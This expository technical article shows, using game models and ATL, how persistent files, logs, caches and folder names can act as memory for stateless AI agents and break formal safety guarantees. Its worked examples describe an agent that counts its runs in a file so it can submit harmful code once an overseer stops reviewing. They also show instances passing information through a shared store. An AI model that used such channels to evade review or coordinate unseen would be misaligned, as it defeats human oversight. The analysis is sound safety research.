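# How files, logs and other environment state undermine formal guarantees about stateless AI agents

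## Stateless AI instances, lasting environments and what a verified guarantee claims

A coding agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. It reads files, runs commands and edits code until it has finished the task. Suppose an agent spends an hour on a payment library and finds that a certain test fails whenever two copies of it run at once. It writes a comment above the test saying so. When the run ends, the software around the model discards the context, which is all the instructions, commands and results the model was working from. The next morning a new run starts with no internal record of the first. It opens the same file, reads the comment, and runs only one copy of the test, so it is acting on something the first run found.

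Most engineers would welcome this, but it complicates proofs about AI systems. These proofs concern a mathematical model of the system, which often treats each run of the AI as stateless, so that nothing it learns can reach another run. If a comment carries the information anyway, the proof may contain no error and still leave open how the deployed system behaves. How much it leaves open depends on what "stateless" means and on what persists after a run ends.

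### In what sense a language model is stateless

A language model is a function from text to text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the notation f(p) → a, for a prompt p and an answer a. The model's parameters do not change between calls and no variables carry over, so the first call can affect the second only if the second prompt includes the relevant text.

Commercial interfaces work the same way. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface through which developers send requests to the company's Claude models is stateless by default, and the developer sends the full conversation again with every request. Developers can even write Claude's earlier replies themselves. (There is an exception in beta: "message threads", in which Anthropic's servers do hold the conversation. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within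 an hour of its last use.)

An agent's run consists of many such calls. The surrounding software resends the growing transcript with each call, so the agent remembers what it did earlier in the run. It loses this memory when the run ends. In a blog post quoted by VentureBeat, Anthropic wrote that each new session "begins with no memory of what came before". A *stateless instance* is one run of an AI model that starts with no internal record of earlier or parallel runs.

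*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) distinguishes three places where a deployed system can hold information: the weights, the current context, and stores outside the model, such as logs, user profiles and documents, from which the product copies pieces back into prompts. "Stateless" describes only the weights, which stay fixed during ordinary use, so a system called stateless may still keep information in the outside stores.

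The lack of private memory limits what an agent can do. The host of a hangman game, for example, has to pick a secret word and stick to it while others guess letters. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) proves that an agent which sees only the public history cannot both keep the secret out of that history and stay consistent with one fixed word. In the paper's experiments, standard models either lost the secret or leaked it. If an agent without private memory needs to retain something, it must store it elsewhere, and a working agent has many places to do that, such as files and logs.

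### What outlives a run

*Environment state* is everything outside the agent that persists and can differ between moments. When one run leaves a piece of it behind and another run can read it, that piece is a *persistent artifact*. The kinds that matter for coding agents are mostly mundane:

- Files that exist for the purpose. Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a directory in which Claude creates, edits and deletes notes that persist between sessions. Anthropic's software adds an instruction to look there before doing anything else, and to assume that the context might vanish at any moment. For long projects Anthropic recommends a progress log, which every session reads at the start and updates before it ends.
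- Guidance and configuration files, such as AGENTS.md, a plain-language instruction file that several coding agents read. *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, uses such files as evidence that somebody has worked with an agent in a repository.
- Commit history and branch names. Agents can advertise their part in a commit, and OpenAI's Codex puts a default prefix on the branches it creates. Users can switch these traces off.
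- Code, comments, shared documents and task queues, all of which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists as media through which one agent's work reaches another.
- Logs and database entries, which accumulate whether or not anybody plans to read them.
- Caches. Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, recall that in July 2026 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another turned a shared package cache into a message board.
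- Names, locations, sizes and dates. As Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* points out, a file called test_utils.py suggests one purpose in a folder of tests and another in a folder of core logic, and a timestamp can hint at whether a file is still relevant.

The folder structure is easy to overlook. An engineer who wipes every note between runs but keeps the folders still leaves information behind. Without writing any notes, one run can create a folder with one of two names, and a later run can read that name by listing the directory.

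*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) defines "artifact" more strictly, as an observation that guarantees an earlier, different observation. In its example, a reader folds the corner of a page when she stops reading, so whenever she sees the folded page, she must have seen it unfolded before. The definition concerns a single agent's observations and requires certainty. The comment in the payment library meets neither requirement, because the second run never saw what the first run saw, and a human colleague might have written the comment. It is still a persistent artifact in the broader sense, which is what matters for isolation between runs.

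*Stigmergy* is coordination through traces in a shared environment, without direct messages. Pierre-Paul Grassé introduced the idea in 1959 from his work on termites. According to Theraulaz and Bonabeau's *A Brief History of Stigmergy*, it explained how a colony's activity can look coordinated while each insect seems to work alone.

### Games, observations and strategies

To prove what an agent can or cannot bring about, a modeller needs to specify precisely what each agent can do and see. *Alternating-time temporal logic with finite-memory strategies* (Vester, 2013) gives the standard definitions. A small example illustrates all of them.

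An AI agent submits one commit to a project per run, and each commit is either sound or harmful. An overseer reads the first two commits and, if both are sound, releases all later ones unread. The agent receives the same task description on every run, with no hint of how many commits came before.

A *game model* (formally a concurrent game structure) consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of players, their available actions, and a rule giving the next state for each combination of actions. Vester writes it as

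G = (States, Agt, Act, Mov, Tab),

where Agt is the set of players, Mov lists the legal actions of each player in each state, and Tab is the rule for the next state. Play goes on for ever, and in every round all players choose at the same time. Labels on the states record the facts of interest. The commit game has five states: *first commit due*, *second commit due*, *later commit due*, *caught* and *live*, the last meaning that harmful code is running. In *second commit due*, for instance, the combination "agent submits harmful code, overseer reads it" leads to *caught*. In *later commit due*, the overseer's only legal action is to release the commit unread, and harmful code leads to *live*. Once play reaches *caught* or *live*, it stays there.

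The model's *observation relation* specifies which states a given player cannot tell apart. It must group states into classes, and a player must have the same legal actions in every state of a class. The agent cannot tell apart the three states in which a commit is due, but the overseer can.

A *strategy* is a rule for choosing actions, and strategies differ in what the rule may use. The player called "agent" is the whole sequence of runs, one per round, so memory here means memory across runs.

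A *memoryless strategy*, the formal counterpart of a stateless instance, picks each action from the current observation alone. Since all commits look alike to the agent, it must submit either sound code every time or harmful code every time. An agent that always submits harmful code is caught at the first review, and one that always submits sound code never gets harmful code released.

A *k-memory strategy* also uses a private internal memory with k possible values. In each round, the player acts on the current value and the current observation, then updates the value. A memoryless strategy is the case k = 1. With three values, the agent can count its commits, making two sound ones and then a harmful one that the overseer doesn't read. Two values are too few, because the agent would either need both to get two sound commits past the overseer or stay on one value forever. In both cases, it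 would have no value left to trigger the harmful commit.

*Perfect recall* is the ability to base each action on the whole sequence of past observations. An agent that could consult the transcripts of all its earlier runs would have perfect recall. It could wait until an overseer stopped reading its commits, and could do so as easily after two hundred commits as after two.

*Coalition ability*, written ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ, means that the players in the group A have strategies that ensure φ whatever the others do. With F for "at some point", ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F *live* means that the agent can get harmful code running whatever the overseer does. When players cannot see everything, Vester also requires the strategies to work from every state that some member of A cannot distinguish from the actual one. The counting strategy meets this requirement because two sound commits followed by a harmful one still lead to *live*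 if play begins at the second commit or later.

So ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F *live* is false for memoryless strategies and for strategies with two memory values, but true with three or more. Vester shows that for every k above one there is a game that a player can win with k memory values but not with k − 1. To win, the player must wait for a fixed number of rounds and then act, although every round after the first looks the same. A player with too few memory values must return to one it has already used before it is time to act, and from then on it repeats its earlier moves.

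Memory matters here only because the agent cannot see which commit is due. If it could, a memoryless rule would be enough for it to write sound code in the first two states and harmful code in the third. Vester records the general fact for alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), the language these ability claims belong to. In games where every player sees the full state, memory does not help a player reach a state, avoid one, or force the next one. A readable comment threatens the whole scheme because an agent that can see the relevant fact does not need to remember it.

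### Why modellers assume statelessness

An overseer who does not trust an AI system would rather rely on limits to what it can do than on its choices. Statelessness appears to provide such a limit. A stateless agent cannot wait out a probation period or continue in one run what it began in another, whatever its motives. In the commit game, this removes the attack entirely. The assumption of statelessness has some basis in fact, since the weights are fixed and the interface keeps nothing between runs by default.

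The assumption also makes the mathematics tractable. *Model checking* is the automatic test of whether a claim such as ⟨⟨agent⟩⟩F *live* holds in a given game. If a player distinguishes n observations and has at most a actions for each, there are at most aⁿ memoryless strategies. That number may be huge, but it is finite, so a program can try each strategy, follow every play that could result, and check whether the goal holds in all of them. Vester shows that with incomplete information, this problem for ATL is in Δ₂ᵖ, the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time if it can consult a solver for NP problems. The problem is still hard in the worst case. It stays in the same class when players have k memory values for a fixed k.

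Under perfect recall, the problem is undecidable with three or more players, even for a claim as simple as "this coalition can avoid a bad state for ever". Two instances of an AI model and an overseer already make three. Requiring finite memory without fixing its size doesn't help, because Vester proves that version undecidable too. A modeller who wants a general procedure that always returns an answer in such games therefore has to set a fixed bound on the players' memory. The simplest bound is no memory, and the vendor's documentation appears to support that assumption.

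The documentation supports the proof less than it appears to, because it establishes only that the model keeps nothing between requests. The proof requires the stronger assumption that earlier runs can affect a run's behaviour only through what the game model lets that run observe.

### The conditional form of a guarantee

In Vester's definitions a formula is never simply true. It is true "with respect to a fixed" game model, in a given state, for a given type of strategy. The notation is

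M, s ⊨ᵢᵣ φ,

where M is the labelled game model, s the starting state, i stands for incomplete information and r for memoryless strategies. Everything to the left of φ is an assumption about the world. Spelled out, a verified guarantee reads: *if* M describes the deployed system, *if* the system starts in s, and *if* its players can use only memoryless strategies over the observations that M grants them, *then* φ holds. The proof establishes the whole conditional. It does not establish the ifs. Somebody has to check those against the actual machine, by finding out which disks persist and which processes can read them.

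In the commit game, a model checker correctly reports that no memoryless strategy gets harmful code live. But if each run leaves a comment in the repository with the number of commits so far, the three states that looked identical to the agent now look different. A rule that uses only the current observation can then distinguish the third commit from the first. Each run is still a fully stateless instance, with fixed weights and an interface that keeps nothing between runs.

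The comment is an *omitted channel*, which is environment state that carries information between runs in the real system but is either missing from the model or hidden from the players in it. The theorem about the five-state game is still true, but it no longer applies to the project once the comments are there. A verified guarantee applies to a deployed system only if the system satisfies the model's assumptions.

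## Formal results: how a readable and writable environment gives a memoryless player memory

In the commit game, an agent needs three private memory values to get harmful code live. A memoryless agent can do the same if it can read and update a number from 0 to 2 in the repository. More generally, in every game model, a memoryless player that can read and write a store with k possible values can ensure exactly what it could with k private memory values.

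### Moving the memory into the game

For any game model G and one of its players, the agent, we can build a larger game, G[k], by adding a store that holds a number from 0 to k − 1.

- A state of G[k] is a pair (s, v), where s is a state of G and v is the number in the store.
- In each round the agent chooses a pair (a, w), which means "take action a and leave w in the store". The other players have the same actions as before.
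- If the players' actions lead from s to s′ in G, they lead from (s, v) to (s′, w) in G[k].
- The agent sees whatever it saw in G, and it also sees v. The other players see what they saw in G.
- The state (s, v) carries the same labels as s, so a goal such as F *live* means the same thing in both games.

The claim to prove is that, for any goal φ about the labels along a play, the agent has a k-memory strategy that ensures φ from s in G if and only if it has a memoryless strategy that ensures φ from (s, 0) in G[k].

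A k-memory strategy is in effect a table. For each memory value and each observation, it lists an action and the next memory value. A memoryless strategy in G[k] is a table too. The agent's observation there consists of what it would see in G plus the number in the store, and for each such combination the table lists an action and a number to write. The two tables have the same format. So take a table from either game and use it in the other, treating the memory value as the number in the store or the reverse. (Number the memory values so that the initial one is 0.)

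Now let the other players make the same moves in both games. Both games start in s, with the memory value and the store at 0. Suppose that at the start of some round both games have the same state of G, and the store matches the memory value. The agent then looks up the same entry in both games, so it takes the same action a and picks the same new number w. Since every player has made the same move in both games, G moves to some state s′ with memory value w, and G[k] moves to (s′, w). The match therefore holds in the next round and, by induction, in every round.

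So every play of one game corresponds to a play of the other with the same labels, and φ holds on both or on neither. This is true whatever the other players do, so a table that ensures φ in one game ensures it in the other. Vester's definition also requires the table to succeed from every starting state that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Because the agent sees the store, those states all have the form (t, 0), where t is a state that looks the same as s to the agent in G. The argument applies to each of them, which completes the proof.

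The "if and only if" also gives modellers an upper bound on what the agent gains. If only this agent uses a file with k possible contents, the file gives it exactly the power of k memory values. The bound rises quickly as stores are added. A folder with two possible names holds one bit, so eight such folders have 256 combinations. If the overseer in the commit game read 200 commits before it stopped, the agent would need 201 memory values, which eight folders could provide.

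The number of states in an agent's private memory multiplies with the number in its outside storage. *Optimal Strategies in Weighted Limit Games (full version)* (2020) states that when a game is extended with a built-in memory, a strategy that needs further memory in the extended game corresponds to a strategy in the original game whose memory is the product of the two. For example, an agent whose private memory can take three values and whose file can take four has at most twelve combined states.

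The construction is standard and also works in models where actions have random outcomes. *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2017) calls it *k-unfolding* and applies it to a single agent that sees only part of the state. The unfolding makes k copies of every state, lets the agent see which copy it is in, and lets each action also choose the next copy. A typical specification requires the agent to reach a goal without passing through a bad state, with more than a given probability. Some controller with k memory values meets the specification in the original model exactly when some memoryless controller meets it in the unfolded one.

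In the tables above, the agent picks the new memory value from what it sees before it acts. Some definitions of memory let the new value depend on what the agent sees afterwards, and Junges and colleagues find that the plain unfolding doesn't work for these. They suggest inserting an intermediate state after every action, so that the agent can see the result before it records anything. Similarly, a coding agent that submits a commit can record whether the tests passed only if its run continues until they finish.

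When each member of a coalition has its own store, the argument also requires that all stores start at 0 and that every member can rely on this. Otherwise, a member who cannot see a teammate's file has to allow for any content in it, and under Vester's definition the joint strategy would have to succeed even when the teammate starts with a wrong number.

### What fails without writing, persistence or reading

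In the construction, the agent can write to the store, the store keeps what it wrote until the next round, and the agent can then read it. If any one of these is missing, the memoryless agent can do no more than it could in G.

If the agent can read the store but nothing ever changes it, the number stays at 0 and the agent uses only the table entries for 0. These entries list one action for each observation in G, so they form a memoryless strategy in G.

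The same happens if the agent writes freely but a clean-up job resets the store to 0 after every round, because each round then begins with a 0 and the agent uses only those entries.

If the store keeps its contents but the agent can't read it, the agent's observation is the same as in G. Its table has one entry per observation, so it takes the same action every time it sees the same thing, even if the store is full of accurate notes. For a language model, reading means the text enters the context, either because the model opens the file with a tool or because the surrounding software copies it into the prompt.

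Real systems can partly meet each of these conditions. The agent does not have to do the writing itself, because many systems keep logs automatically. In *Optimal Strategies in Weighted Limit Games*, a fixed rule updates the memory as play goes on, and the player only consults it. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) describes a memory that always holds the last k observations. Such a log supports only strategies that can use what the rule records. In the commit game, a log that shows a fixed number of recent observations, and starts out filled with copies of the first one, is useless to the agent because every entry reads "a commit is due", whichever commit it is. If the log instead starts empty and gains a line per run, the agent can count the lines, which is all it needs. Vester makes a similar distinction between strategies that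 remember only the last few states and k-memory strategies, in which the player decides what to store.

Persistence can also be partial, if something occasionally wipes the store. In the commit game, a single wipe only delays the attack. The agent finds a 0, restarts its count, and submits harmful code one or two commits later, depending on how far the count had got. Wiping blocks the attack only if it happens at least every two commits. Odd-numbered commits then all begin with an empty store, and even-numbered commits all begin with whatever a run writes when it finds the store empty. An agent that submits harmful code in either situation therefore does so within the first two commits, which the overseer reads. This holds for a store of any size. If the wipe comes only after every third commit, the attack works, because the agent reaches the third commit with its count intact.

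### The waiting game with a tally file

Vester's waiting game is difficult only because the player must remember how many rounds have passed. The player has two actions, *wait* and *go*, and wins only by waiting for the first k rounds and going in the next one. With k = 4, the game has a starting state s₀, four further states s₁ to s₄, a winning state and a losing state. Waiting moves the player from each state to the next, from s₀ up to s₄. Going in s₄ wins. Going any earlier loses, and so does waiting in s₄. The player can make only two observations, *start* in s₀ and *later* in every other state.

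A memoryless strategy assigns one action to *start* and one to *later*, so there are four such strategies. The two that go at *start* lose in round one. The strategy that waits at *start* and goes at *later* loses in round two. The strategy that always waits loses in round five.

Three private memory values are still too few, because the player sees *later* four times in a row. By round five it has returned to a value it already used, so it can only repeat an earlier move.

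With a file that holds a number from 0 to 3, the memoryless player can follow this rule. At *start*, it waits and writes 0. At *later*, it waits and writes the next number if the number in the file is below 3, and it goes if the number is 3.

| Round | State | Player sees | Number in file | Action | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | s₀ | *start* | 0 | wait | 0 |
| 2 | s₁ | *later* | 0 | wait | 1 |
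| 3 | s₂ | *later* | 1 | wait | 2 |
| 4 | s₃ | *later* | 2 | wait | 3 |
| 5 | s₄ | *later* | 3 | go | 3 |

The player wins by going in s₄. The rule uses only the current screen and the current file, so each round could be a separate run of a language model with an empty context. The rule also works if the file contains a leftover number from an earlier game, because the player overwrites that number in round one.

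An automatic log of the last four observations would work as well as the tally. The player would wait until all four entries read *later*, which first happens in round five. A log of three entries would fail because it looks the same in rounds four and five.

Wiping the file does more harm in this game than in the commit game. If somebody resets the file to 0 between rounds three and four, the player writes 1 in round four, reads 1 in round five, waits, and loses. An occasional wipe therefore defeats a plan that depends on exact timing, but only delays one that can restart without losing.

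### A shared bit as a message

In the results so far, the same player writes and reads. Two players who share a store can do something that no amount of private memory allows.

A reader and an announcer play a game against an opponent. In round one, the opponent sets a bit to 0 or 1. In round two, the reader sees the bit but can only pass its turn. In round three, the announcer has to name the bit, and the reader and announcer win if the answer is correct. The announcer never sees the bit, so rounds two and three look the same to it whether the bit is 0 or 1.

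Suppose both players have perfect recall. The reader remembers the bit but has no way to pass it to the announcer, so when the announcer has to speak, its whole history of observations is the same whether the bit is 0 or 1. Its strategy depends only on that history, so it gives the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one of them. The claim ⟨⟨reader, announcer⟩⟩F *win* is therefore false for perfect recall. It is also false for every k-memory strategy, since these use no more of the past than perfect recall does.

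Adding one bit of storage that the reader can write and the announcer can read lets two memoryless players ensure a win. In round two, the reader copies what it sees into the store. In round three, the announcer names whatever the store contains, so it says "zero" if the opponent chose 0 and "one" if the opponent chose 1. Both players are still memoryless because their rules use only the current observation, and their coordination through the store is a minimal example of stigmergy.

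The three conditions still apply, but they now involve two players. The reader writes to the store, the store persists, and the announcer reads it. If the announcer also has private memory, the reader can send it a message of any length through a single shared bit, one bit per round.

A modeller who learns that instances can leave files behind might try to repair a memoryless model by giving each instance k private memory values, or even perfect recall, and checking the property again. The theorem above justifies this repair if the model treats all the runs as one player and k is at least the number of possible file contents. If the model treats the instances as separate players, adding private memory can fail to capture how the file lets one instance pass information to another. In the message game, the model with added memory would still imply that the announcer cannot reliably name the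 bit.

### Where extra memory adds ability

Memory does not help in every game. Vester compares memoryless strategies, k-memory strategies for each k, finite memory of any size, and perfect recall by which claims ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ each makes true. Whether more memory makes more claims true depends on what the players can see and which goals φ the language allows. In ATL, a goal can be that something holds in the next round, that it holds forever, or that one thing holds until another does ("at some point" is a special case of the last). The richer language ATL\* allows any combination of such conditions, for example that something happens in exactly five rounds or infinitely many times.

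| Goals | What the players see | Does each extra memory value add ability? | Does perfect recall add to finite memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATL | everything | no | no |
| ATL | part of the state | yes | yes |
| ATL\* | everything | yes | no |
| ATL\* | part of the state | yes | yes |

"Yes" means that the extra memory makes a difference in at least one game. Extra memory never makes a true claim of the plain form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ false, because a player can leave the additional value unused. Vester points out that negation reverses this, so extra memory can make a true negated claim false. For example, the statement that the agent cannot get harmful code live is true with two memory values and false with three.

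In ATL with complete information, the current state contains everything a coalition needs to choose its next move. If the coalition can force the game into a goal state, each state from which it can do so has a rank, the number of rounds it needs in the worst case. In every state of rank above zero, the coalition has a joint action that leads to a lower rank whatever the other players do. By taking that action whenever it is in that state, it reaches the goal without remembering how it got there. To avoid a bad state for ever, in each state it takes an action that keeps the game among the states from which it can still avoid the bad one. For a goal about the next round, only the first move counts. Vester reduces the coalition's problem to a game between two players who take turns, then relies on an earlier result that such goals need no memory.

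This argument fails under incomplete information because the coalition can't always determine the rank of the current state. In the waiting game, s₁ has rank 4 and s₄ has rank 1. The two states require opposite actions, but the player can't tell them apart. Memory supplies the information missing from the observation. Since the waiting game exists for every k, each additional memory value helps in some game.

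With ATL\* goals, memory can matter even when the players see everything, because the goal may refer to the past. In Vester's example, a single player can wait in a state as long as it likes or go, and each time it goes, a fact p is true for one round. The goal is that p holds in exactly k rounds. The player has to count, because the state doesn't record how many rounds have passed. Visiting two places in turn forever also takes memory, because a memoryless player always turns the same way at the junction between them. One bit of memory is enough to alternate. With complete information, finite memory is always enough for such goals, which is why perfect recall adds nothing in the third row.

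With incomplete information, no finite amount of memory may be enough to win. In one of Vester's games, two teammates wait for a signal that an adversary may send after any number of rounds. They must then respond with a sequence of symbols, and the correct sequence is different for every number of rounds. After the signal, a teammate's observations are the same however long the wait was, so its memory value at that moment determines everything it plays. A teammate with k memory values can therefore produce at most k different responses, and the adversary can send the signal after a number of rounds that requires another one. Teammates with perfect recall can win, so a log that grows with every round is enough for this game, while a fixed-size note for each player is not.

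### Storage without a limit

If the store can grow without limit, each run can append its observation to a log, and the next run can read the whole history. A memoryless rule applied to that log is a strategy with perfect recall. Reading the whole history is an idealisation, because a language model reads only a bounded amount of text per call. What such a model can do with a store much larger than its context is a question about computation.

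A deterministic language model with a bounded context can do relatively little on its own, because it is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a finite number of internal states. A Turing machine, the standard model of general computation, combines a finite controller of this sort with an unlimited tape. At each step it reads one symbol on the tape, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape.

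Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, built such a machine from Google's language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B without changing its weights. The outside memory is a dictionary that stores text under names. It holds the contents of each tape cell, the position of the read/write head, and the next prompt. In each cycle, a small program fetches that prompt, inserts the symbol at the head's position, and sends the result to the model. It then searches the model's answer for assignments and carries them out in the dictionary. The cycle repeats until the next prompt is the word "halt".

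Schuurmans simulated a known universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols. Each state became a prompt with some worked examples and one instruction. In state A, for instance, the machine leaves the symbol as it is and moves right. It switches to state B if the symbol was 0 and stays in A if it was 1. Two symbols in 15 states make 30 cases, but one state ignores the symbol, which leaves 29 different prompts. Schuurmans ran all 29, with the model always choosing its most likely next word, and got the correct output each time. No other prompt occurs during the simulation, so those checks cover computations of any length. The rest of the proof shows by induction, as for G[k], that the dictionary agrees with the tape, head position and state of the Turing machine after every cycle.

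The model is memoryless because each call starts from the prompt alone, and even the simulated machine's state is stored in the dictionary. The result therefore rules out the safety argument that a system made of stateless calls can perform only simple computations.

A stateless agent's computational power depends on how it can use its external store. *Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) studies a stateless agent that moves around a graph of notes and sees only a few neighbouring notes at a time. If the agent can rewrite old notes, it can simulate any Turing machine. If it can only break its task into subtasks, return to the parent task when one is done, and never revise a completed note, it has only the power of a pushdown automaton, a finite machine with a stack from which it can read only the top item. The paper also shows that an agent that can't alter old notes still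 has the power of a Turing machine if it can retrieve them through references that carry information about its position in the history.

No real store is unlimited. *Neural Paging* (2026) restates the universality result for agents with external memory, with the explicit assumption that the memory grows with the length of the input. A computer with a finite disk is also formally a finite automaton, but this has little practical significance because a one-gigabyte disk has about 2⁸ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ ⁰⁰⁰ possible contents. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a more informative bound. If a Turing machine with one tape solves a problem in t steps using s cells of tape, an agent with a fixed context size can solve it with storage proportional to s and a number of model calls proportional to t. The agent can therefore solve more problems as its disk space grows, with no threshold at which it becomes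 universal.

How much of the work the language model did is open to dispute, because the program around it parsed the answers and updated the dictionary. In *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) concede that this weakens the earlier result, since the parsers take over part of the computation. Their new version has no parsers. The model reads a short window at the front of a long text, its output goes to the end, and the window moves forward, so the text works as a queue that the model keeps cycling through. They showed that 2,027 rules are enough to simulate the same universal machine this way, and that Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 applied every rule correctly with a single system prompt. The text must still be able to grow without limit, and something outside the model must still store it.

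The 2023 experiment also took careful engineering. Schuurmans calls the model's behaviour brittle, reports that some other models failed, and could not get reliable results from instructions of the form "if, then, otherwise". The 2024 result suggests that later models handle such rules better. But both experiments made the model deterministic, while deployed models usually pick their words partly at random. Even a small chance of error at each step makes a long computation likely to fail. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 30-step computation finishes without error about 74% of the time, and a 1,000-step computation almost never does.

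*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much external memory helps language models and what new errors it brings. Three models were given 1,300 arithmetic expressions with between 1 and 30 operations. They either answered in a single response or worked in a loop, where the model chose and calculated one operation at a time and the result was written back into the stored expression, until one number was left. At 30 operations, the loop was more accurate by 18 to 35 percentage points, depending on the model. On short expressions it was sometimes no better or even worse, since a single wrong step makes the final answer wrong. For GLM4.5-air, the only model whose errors were broken down by type, the loop reduced mathematical mistakes from 341 to 126 but increased other failures, such as badly formatted or truncated output, from 11 to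 90. Its overall accuracy rose from 73% to 83%. Two of the three models have only about 8 billion parameters, so these error rates are weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026.

None of these experiments tests whether an agent would start using its files this way unprompted. Schuurmans wrote the program, and the model executed it one step at a time. Similarly, the theorem about G[k] proves that a winning table exists, but not that any particular agent would find it. Even so, one successful strategy is enough to disprove a guarantee that no strategy succeeds.

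Universality also concerns only what an agent can compute from the information it already has. With an unlimited private disk, the announcer in the message game could simulate any Turing machine but still could not reliably name the bit.

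## Formal results: which guarantees fail when environment state is left out

The commit game's guarantee that the agent cannot get harmful code live fails once the agent can keep a count of its runs in a file. Other guarantees about the same kind of system can still hold when such a file exists, depending on whose abilities they describe.

Let AI be the coalition of AI instances, H the human overseers with the software they control, and *breach* the event that must not happen. A modeller can state safety in two ways:

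- The *cannot-force claim*, ¬⟨⟨AI⟩⟩F *breach*, means that the AI instances have no strategies that ensure a breach.
- The *can-prevent claim*, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩G ¬*breach*, means that the overseers have strategies that ensure there is never a breach. (G stands for "at every point".)

A file that only lets AI runs remember things and exchange messages can invalidate a claim that the runs cannot force an outcome, but not a claim that an outcome can be prevented.

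### Whose memory a claim limits

The reason lies in how *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) defines an outcome. F_A is a set of strategies, one for each player in a group A. The set out(q, F_A) contains every play q₀, q₁, q₂, … that starts in q and in which each step results from some combination of legal moves where the members of A follow their strategies. The claim ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ is true if some choice of F_A makes φ hold on every play in that set.

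The players outside A only have to make legal moves. They need not follow any strategy, so the set includes plays in which they act differently in consecutive rounds that look the same to them. The same is true in Vester's version, which the earlier examples used. There, restricting a claim to memoryless strategies restricts only the members of A.

In a cannot-force claim, the AI instances are the members of A, and the claim means that every strategy available to them has at least one outcome without a breach. Limiting their memory leaves fewer strategies to check. But if the model omits a channel, such as a file or log, the instances may have a strategy that guarantees a breach and was never checked.

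In a can-prevent claim, A contains the overseers but not the AI instances. The outcomes already include everything the AI could legally do, including whatever it would do with a perfect record of its earlier runs. Memory may help the AI find a harmful sequence of actions, but the overseers' strategy already has to handle that sequence.

If the overseers have a strategy σ that prevents a breach in G, the same strategy prevents one in G[k], where the AI also has a store with k possible values. Suppose the overseers follow σ in G[k] and ignore the store. Deleting the store values v₀, v₁, … from any resulting play (s₀, v₀), (s₁, v₁), … leaves a play of G, because writing to the store never affects where the other actions lead. This play follows σ, so it contains no breach, and since the labels in G[k] are the same as in G, the original play contains none either. The overseers can't see the store,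 so Vester's definition requires σ to work for every initial store value, and the same argument applies to each of them.

This proof does not depend on what the AI sees or how large the store is, so it also covers an endless log, a folder that many instances share, and files the overseers do not know about.

Cannot-force claims have the opposite weakness, because they do not depend on what the overseers observe. Such a claim can be true even if the overseers see nothing, as long as some response of theirs, perhaps a lucky one, would avert the breach.

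### Both claims in the waiting game

In the waiting game, the player wins by waiting four times and then going. If the breach is defined as the winning state, a memoryless player can force the breach only with the tally file.

This game has no overseers, so H is empty and the can-prevent claim becomes "every play avoids a breach". That claim is false with or without a file, because *wait, wait, wait, wait, go* is a legal play. A model checker would return this play as a counterexample even though no memoryless player can produce it. A modeller who had chosen this claim would therefore have learned of the danger before considering files.

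We can now add an overseer who chooses each round whether to lock the exit. Going while it is locked leads to the losing state, so the overseer can prevent a breach by locking it every round, whatever tally the player keeps.

| Claim | No file | Tally file |
|---|---|---|
| The player cannot force a breach | true | false |
| Every play avoids a breach | false | false |
| An overseer with a lock can prevent a breach | true | true |

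The same is true of the commit game. The claim "the overseer can keep harmful code from going live" is false even before any comment appears in the repository, because the overseer has to release every later commit without reading it. If the overseer is allowed to read every commit and reject harmful ones, the claim is true no matter how well the agent counts.

A can-prevent claim is harder to establish because somebody needs real control over the system, and keeping that control may be expensive. The overseers also have to use it, since a proof that they can prevent an outcome doesn't guarantee that they will. However, Alur and colleagues point out that designing a controller amounts to model checking a formula of this kind, so engineers can install the strategy that the check finds.

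A modeller can also make the can-prevent claim depend on statelessness by accident. This happens if the rules of the game force the agent to repeat its action whenever its observation repeats, because the game then leaves out plays in which a real agent would act differently the second time.

### When neither side can force the result

If the overseers can prevent a breach, the AI cannot force one. If both sides had successful strategies from the actual state, the play that results from using both would contain a breach and also not contain one.

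The reverse inference fails under incomplete information. Suppose an overseer will merge two branches but has time to review only one of them first. The overseer chooses which branch to review, and the AI then puts harmful code in one of the two without knowing which was chosen. The code goes live if it is in the unreviewed branch.

The AI cannot force harmful code through, because the overseer may have picked whichever branch the AI's strategy selects. Perfect recall doesn't help, since nothing in the AI's past reveals the pick. The overseer can't prevent a breach either, because the AI may choose the other branch. The claim that the AI cannot force a breach is therefore true even though harmful code gets through half the time if both sides choose at random. If the overseer then records the pick in a calendar file that the AI can read, the AI can force a breach, and the claim becomes false.

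This gap doesn't arise in games like these if players take turns and see everything, because the AI could see the pick before choosing a branch. Simultaneous moves are enough to create it. In an example from Alur and colleagues, a process sets x to true or false while its environment sets y. If the environment has to choose y without seeing the new x, the process can't force the two values to differ in the next state, and the environment can't force them to be equal. If the environment can base y on the new x, it can keep them equal forever. Both versions have the same possible plays, so a list of those plays doesn't determine which outcomes each player can force.

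A game is *determined* if one side has a winning strategy. *A Hennessy-Milner Theorem for ATL with Imperfect Information* (2020) describes a special class of multiplayer games with imperfect information that is determined, and presents it as the first known example of its kind for games played over infinite trees. A modeller therefore needs a proof before assuming that a game with imperfect information is determined.

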